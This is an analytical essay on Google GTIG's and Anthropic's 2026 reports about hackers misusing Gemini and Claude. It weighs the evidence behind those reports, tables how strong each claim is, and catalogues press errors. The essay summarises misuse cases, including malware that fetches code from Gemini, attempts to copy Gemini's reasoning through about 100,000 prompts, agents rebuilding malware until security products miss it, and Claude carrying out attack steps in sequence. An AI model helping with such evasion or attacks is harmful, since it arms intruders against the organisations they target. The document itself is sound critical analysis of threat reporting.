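Schneier's other objection is economic. He said on Google Cloud's podcast that many companies find it cheaper to be vulnerable than to be secure, because much of the cost of a breach falls on other people. A company that loses its customers' records may pay for a year of credit monitoring, while the customers deal with the fraud. Better tools will make quick repairs cheaper, but a company that doesn't bear the cost of a breach has little reason to buy the tools.

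## What the evidence can show and how the press reported it

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) bases its account of state hackers mainly on what they typed into Gemini. Google can examine requests to its own services, and GTIG picks out those from accounts it has linked to groups it tracks. In its May 2026 report, GTIG also named its own research and Mandiant's work for organizations that have suffered break-ins as sources. The February report also draws on evidence from outside Gemini. For example, GTIG learned about HONESTCUE from malware samples and about COINBAIT from the code of a phishing site.

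### Who is missing from Google's records

A group appears in Gemini's records only if its members use AI, choose Gemini for at least some of their work, and leave a clue to who they are. For any country:

hackers Google sees = hackers who use AI × share who use Gemini × share of those whom Google identifies

Google knows only how many hackers it has identified using Gemini. Suppose 100 hackers in one country use AI, 60 percent of them use Gemini, and Google identifies half of those. Google would count 30 hackers. Suppose 200 hackers in another country use AI, but only 20 percent of them use Gemini, and they hide well enough that Google identifies one in ten. Google would count four, even though the second country has twice as many hackers using AI. Readers therefore can't use the February report to rank countries by how many of their hackers use AI.

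Russia may be a real case of this. GTIG described no Russian hacking group in February, but in its September 2026 report Anthropic described one that used Claude at every stage of its operations. Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. The hackers spied on Ukrainian and European governments and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They had AI agents check whether security products detected their malware and, if so, rebuild it until the products no longer did. Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, so the group may have started after the period GTIG covered. Even if it was already active, anyone relying on Gemini's records alone could easily have missed it.

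The records also can't show that hackers prefer Gemini, because they cover only Gemini users. Google has no comparable records for ChatGPT or Claude, and GTIG noted that TEMP.Hex and APT42 also used other AI tools. To find out which model a group prefers, someone would have to combine several companies' records and work out which accounts belong to the same people.

GTIG's statement that it had "not yet observed" a breakthrough by hackers has the same limit. A group that had made one would have good reason to keep it off Google's servers.

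### What GTIG published

For most groups, GTIG published a paragraph describing what the hackers asked for. It also published diagrams showing where requests from APT31, UNC795, APT41 and APT42 fit in the attack lifecycle. It quoted one prompt from APT31, part of one from the campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning, and three of HONESTCUE's requests. Anyone who registers for a free account can also get technical indicators, such as web addresses and file fingerprints, that help other defenders look for the same attackers.

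Anyone with a sample of the HONESTCUE malware can check that it contains a request to Gemini. But nobody outside Google can confirm that UNC2970 asked about engineers' salaries, because GTIG did not publish the group's prompts and there is no malware to examine in that case.

GTIG did not say how many accounts or requests it had linked to any hacking group. The only large number in the report, 100,000 prompts, concerns the copying of Gemini.

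GTIG also gave no success rates and did not compare the attacks with similar ones carried out without AI, so readers cannot work out how much Gemini helped.

Google may be able to attempt such a comparison, because Mandiant has tracked UNC2970 since 2021, before Gemini existed. Mandiant could count how many people the group approached each month before and after the hackers started using the model. The result would be rough, because the group may also have hired more hackers or received new orders in the meantime.

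### Three grades of evidence

The report's claims fall into three grades:

- **Seen:** GTIG has the requests, or the malware that sends them.
- **Tied to a campaign:** someone also saw an attack that used the results.
- **Inferred:** GTIG concluded something about a purpose, a cause or a benefit that it did not observe directly.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UNC2970 researched companies, jobs and salaries | Seen | GTIG reports no job offer based on the research |
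| APT42 asked for personas to suit a target's biography | Seen | GTIG describes no message that used one |
| APT31 had Gemini analyze test results for US targets | Seen | GTIG reports no break-in |
| UNC795 used Gemini several days a week | Seen | GTIG describes no victim |
| HONESTCUE gets code from Gemini | Seen | The request is in the malware, but GTIG reports no victims |
| UNC6418 attacked the accounts it had looked up | Tied to a campaign | The same accounts received phishing messages |
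| Criminals spread ATOMIC through shared chats | Tied to a campaign | Huntress investigated an infection |
| TEMP.Hex's research helped its campaign in Pakistan | Inferred | The targets were similar, but GTIG does not say they were the same |
| An AI tool helped to build COINBAIT | Inferred | The code contains Lovable's name |
| The 100,000 prompts were meant to copy Gemini's reasoning | Inferred | The questions covered many tasks and languages |
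| UNC795's code auditor shows an interest in agents | Inferred | GTIG itself writes "likely" |
| AI lets hackers attack faster and on a broader scale | Inferred | GTIG published no measurements |

An inferred claim can still be very probable. It is hard to explain Lovable's name in COINBAIT's code unless someone used Lovable.

Only two campaigns fall in the middle grade. Criminals carried out one, and GTIG does not know who was behind the other. The February report therefore has good evidence of what hackers GTIG ties to a country asked Gemini, but it does not show them using any of the answers in an attack. GTIG may have evidence of such use that it has kept private.

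Some of GTIG's sentences combine what it observed with what it inferred. It wrote that hackers probably belonging to APT41 used Gemini "to accelerate the development and deployment of malicious tooling". GTIG saw the requests for help, but "accelerate" is an inference. Its statement that AI "significantly" augmented APT42's research also combines the two.

Even the top-grade claims depend on GTIG having linked each account to the right group. The records show that someone using an account asked about Hexstrike, but GTIG had to conclude from other evidence, which it does not publish, that this person worked for APT31. Of these groups, GTIG qualifies the link only for APT41, with the word "likely".

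### Google's interest in the story

Ars Technica observed in February that Google cast itself as both victim and hero in its account. Google has commercial reasons to do so because it sells security services. The web page with GTIG's report begins with an invitation to request a demonstration of its product Google Threat Intelligence.

Google used its strongest wording for the copying of Gemini, which threatens its own business. Its announcement called this "a type of corporate espionage" and said other businesses with AI models would probably face it soon (Google, 2026). GTIG described people who asked Gemini questions through access that could be legitimate, whereas "corporate espionage" suggests a break-in or a bribed employee.

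Google sells security products, so it benefits if hackers seem dangerous, but it also benefits if Gemini seems hard to misuse. Its admission that Gemini helped APT42 invent personas is fairly credible because it doesn't help Gemini's reputation. Readers have more reason to be careful with claims that serve both interests, such as the claim that Google recognized the copying campaign in real time or that Gemini can now refuse to help with attacks of this kind. GTIG gave no figures for how well either defense worked.

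In Google's defense, only an AI company can see what hackers ask its model, so without reports from companies that have a stake in the subject, the public would know very little. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic publish similar reports, and The Record noted that Google's findings matched much of what other AI companies had reported over the previous two years. This agreement gives the findings some support because each company examines different user accounts, but the companies also have similar incentives. Anthropic published its September report while planning to go public, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station.

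An independent auditor could check how many accounts a company closed, and how often its model refused, without making anyone's prompts public.

### How Anthropic counted the misuse of Claude

In June 2026, Anthropic published the kind of numbers that GTIG's report lacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched the activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalog of attack methods, which gave them 13,873 observations.

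The hackers had used Claude for all 14 of the catalog's broad categories, so Anthropic too could have said that they used AI at every stage. But they used it very unevenly:

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware and other attack capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a breached computer | 55.9% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% |

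Four categories that mostly come late in an attack (gaining higher privileges, moving through a network, removing data and causing damage) together made up only 8.7 percent of the observations. Most of the accounts probably belonged to people quite unlike APT31, so Gemini's records might show a different pattern, but GTIG's February report doesn't include enough information to tell.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. An account could get up to 35 points for the hacker's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

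Better detection may explain part of this apparent rapid increase in danger, as the paper acknowledges. The paper covers only 832 of the banned accounts, chosen because there was enough detail about them, which probably favors hackers who used Claude a lot. Claude itself graded the hackers' technical skill. The score counts possible damage as well as actual damage, so a rise does not necessarily mean that more people were harmed.

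One result suggests that counting techniques can miss what matters most. The Chinese state-sponsored group GTG-1002, whose campaign Anthropic had described in November 2025, got the maximum score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, above the median of 16, but several low-risk hackers had used more. GTG-1002 was different because it had built a system in which Claude carried out one step after another, and ATT&CK has no entry for that.

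Anthropic's September 2026 report is closer to GTIG's in method. It consists mainly of case studies, which Anthropic warns are notable examples rather than typical misuse. But it often reports what the hackers achieved. In one case, hackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, hackers took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

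Anthropic could see more partly because these hackers had Claude run their attack tools. The tools' output passes through Claude, so the company's records can include the break-in itself. If a hacker only asks Gemini for advice, Google sees the question and the answer but not what the hacker does next. Providers may therefore learn more about attacks as hackers automate them, at least when the hackers use a commercial model.

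In the September report, Anthropic set out to measure how much AI had added to the hackers' speed, scale and depth. Anthropic gives times and totals, but bases the comparison on its own judgment that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Neither Anthropic nor Google has shown what the same hackers could do without a model.

### Which findings the press led with

Many outlets led with the claim that hackers used Gemini at every stage of an attack. BleepingComputer (*Google says hackers are abusing Gemini AI for all attacks stages*) and Tom's Hardware both put it in their headlines. PCWorld's *State-sponsored hackers love Gemini, Google says* (2026) focused instead on the hackers' supposed preference for Gemini, while ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* began with GTIG's description of language models as "essential tools".

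| Outlet | What it led with | GTIG's "no breakthrough" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| BleepingComputer | Hackers use Gemini at all stages | Not in the opening |
| Tom's Hardware | Gemini is a core part of state hackers' attacks | Reported only for malware |
| The Record | Chinese, North Korean and Iranian groups "supercharge" attacks | Left out |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Many state groups use AI throughout an attack | Left out |
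| PCWorld | Gemini is the hackers' favorite model | Left out |
| ITPro | Language models have become essential to state hackers | Kept, as no "paradigm shift" |

NBC News and Android Authority (2026) led with the attempts to copy Gemini. The verdict concerns state hackers and propagandists, so it is less relevant to that story.

Reporters could easily find the verdict, which GTIG put in the second paragraph of its summary. The sentence about "all stages" comes much later, in a section on coding. But Google also left the verdict out of its own announcement. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported GTIG's equivalent finding, that hackers had not used Gemini to create new methods of attack.

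Without the verdict, readers can easily take "all stages" to mean more than GTIG claimed. BleepingComputer wrote that hackers used Gemini to "support" all stages. ThaiCERT's summary of that story, *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026), described attacks from beginning to end instead of support. McCann (2026), in *State-Sponsored Hackers Turn Google's AI Into Full-Spectrum Attack Assistant*, wrote that hackers were "systematically" exploiting Gemini in every phase and called the findings a significant evolution, although GTIG had published nearly the same sentence about all stages in November.

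Tom's Hardware called Gemini's role in every part of an attack "a new paradigm shift". GTIG had written that it had not seen experimental malware cause any "revolutionary paradigm shifts". ITPro applied that remark to state hackers in general, which is not quite what GTIG wrote there but agrees with the conclusion in the report's summary.

PCWorld made the most misleading claim, writing that Gemini was apparently the model "of choice" for state-sponsored attacks, "according to Google itself". But GTIG never compared Gemini with other models. The article covered APT31's prompt better, explaining that Gemini can't tell a genuine security researcher from a hacker because they do much of the same work.

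### Wrong countries and wrong groups

Several outlets misidentified the hackers. Phillips called UNC2970 a Chinese-linked organization, although GTIG describes it as backed by the North Korean government. Two paragraphs later, his article discusses North Koreans who apply for jobs at defense companies, so the error obscured the connection between two North Korean hiring schemes. CyberScoop made the reverse mistake when it attributed UNC795's frequent use of Gemini to a North Korean group.

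Such mistakes are easy to make because a label like UNC2970 doesn't indicate a country. The names Google introduced in July 2026 do, but they don't cover groups that still have a UNC number.

ITPro misprinted UNC6418, the group that attacked accounts in Ukraine, as UNC6148. GTIG had used that label in July 2025 for different hackers, who broke into SonicWall remote-access devices, so a security team that looked it up would prepare for the wrong attack. ITPro also called UNC5356 an APT, although GTIG describes it as a group that hacks for money.

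The subheading in Tom's Hardware lists hackers from Iran, China, India and Russia, but neither GTIG's text nor the rest of the article mentions India. The subheading omits North Korea, though the article describes what North Korean hackers did. The article also states that all the state hackers Google tracked used Gemini for propaganda, including memes meant to anger Western audiences. GTIG linked the propaganda to China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and did not say whom it was meant for.

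### Who tried to copy Gemini

The press had the most trouble reporting who had tried to copy AI models. GTIG attributed the attempts to private companies and researchers, and said it had seen no direct attacks on advanced AI models by the state groups it tracks. ITPro first wrote that researchers had observed APTs copying models, then, a few paragraphs later, that private companies and researchers had done it "rather than APTs". Infosecurity Magazine first said that criminals had tried to hijack AI models, then correctly named researchers and companies as the source. TechRadar's *AI malware, Gemini lures and more* said only that models were being cloned by "threat actors", a term most readers would take to mean hackers. Security Affairs distinguished the two groups, writing that private firms and researchers had tried to clone the models while state-backed hackers used AI for research and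 phishing.

GTIG's wording made the confusion likely. GTIG calls the copying an "attack" and the people who do it "adversaries" and "attackers", words it also uses for spies. It also discusses these people first in a report that is mostly about hackers.
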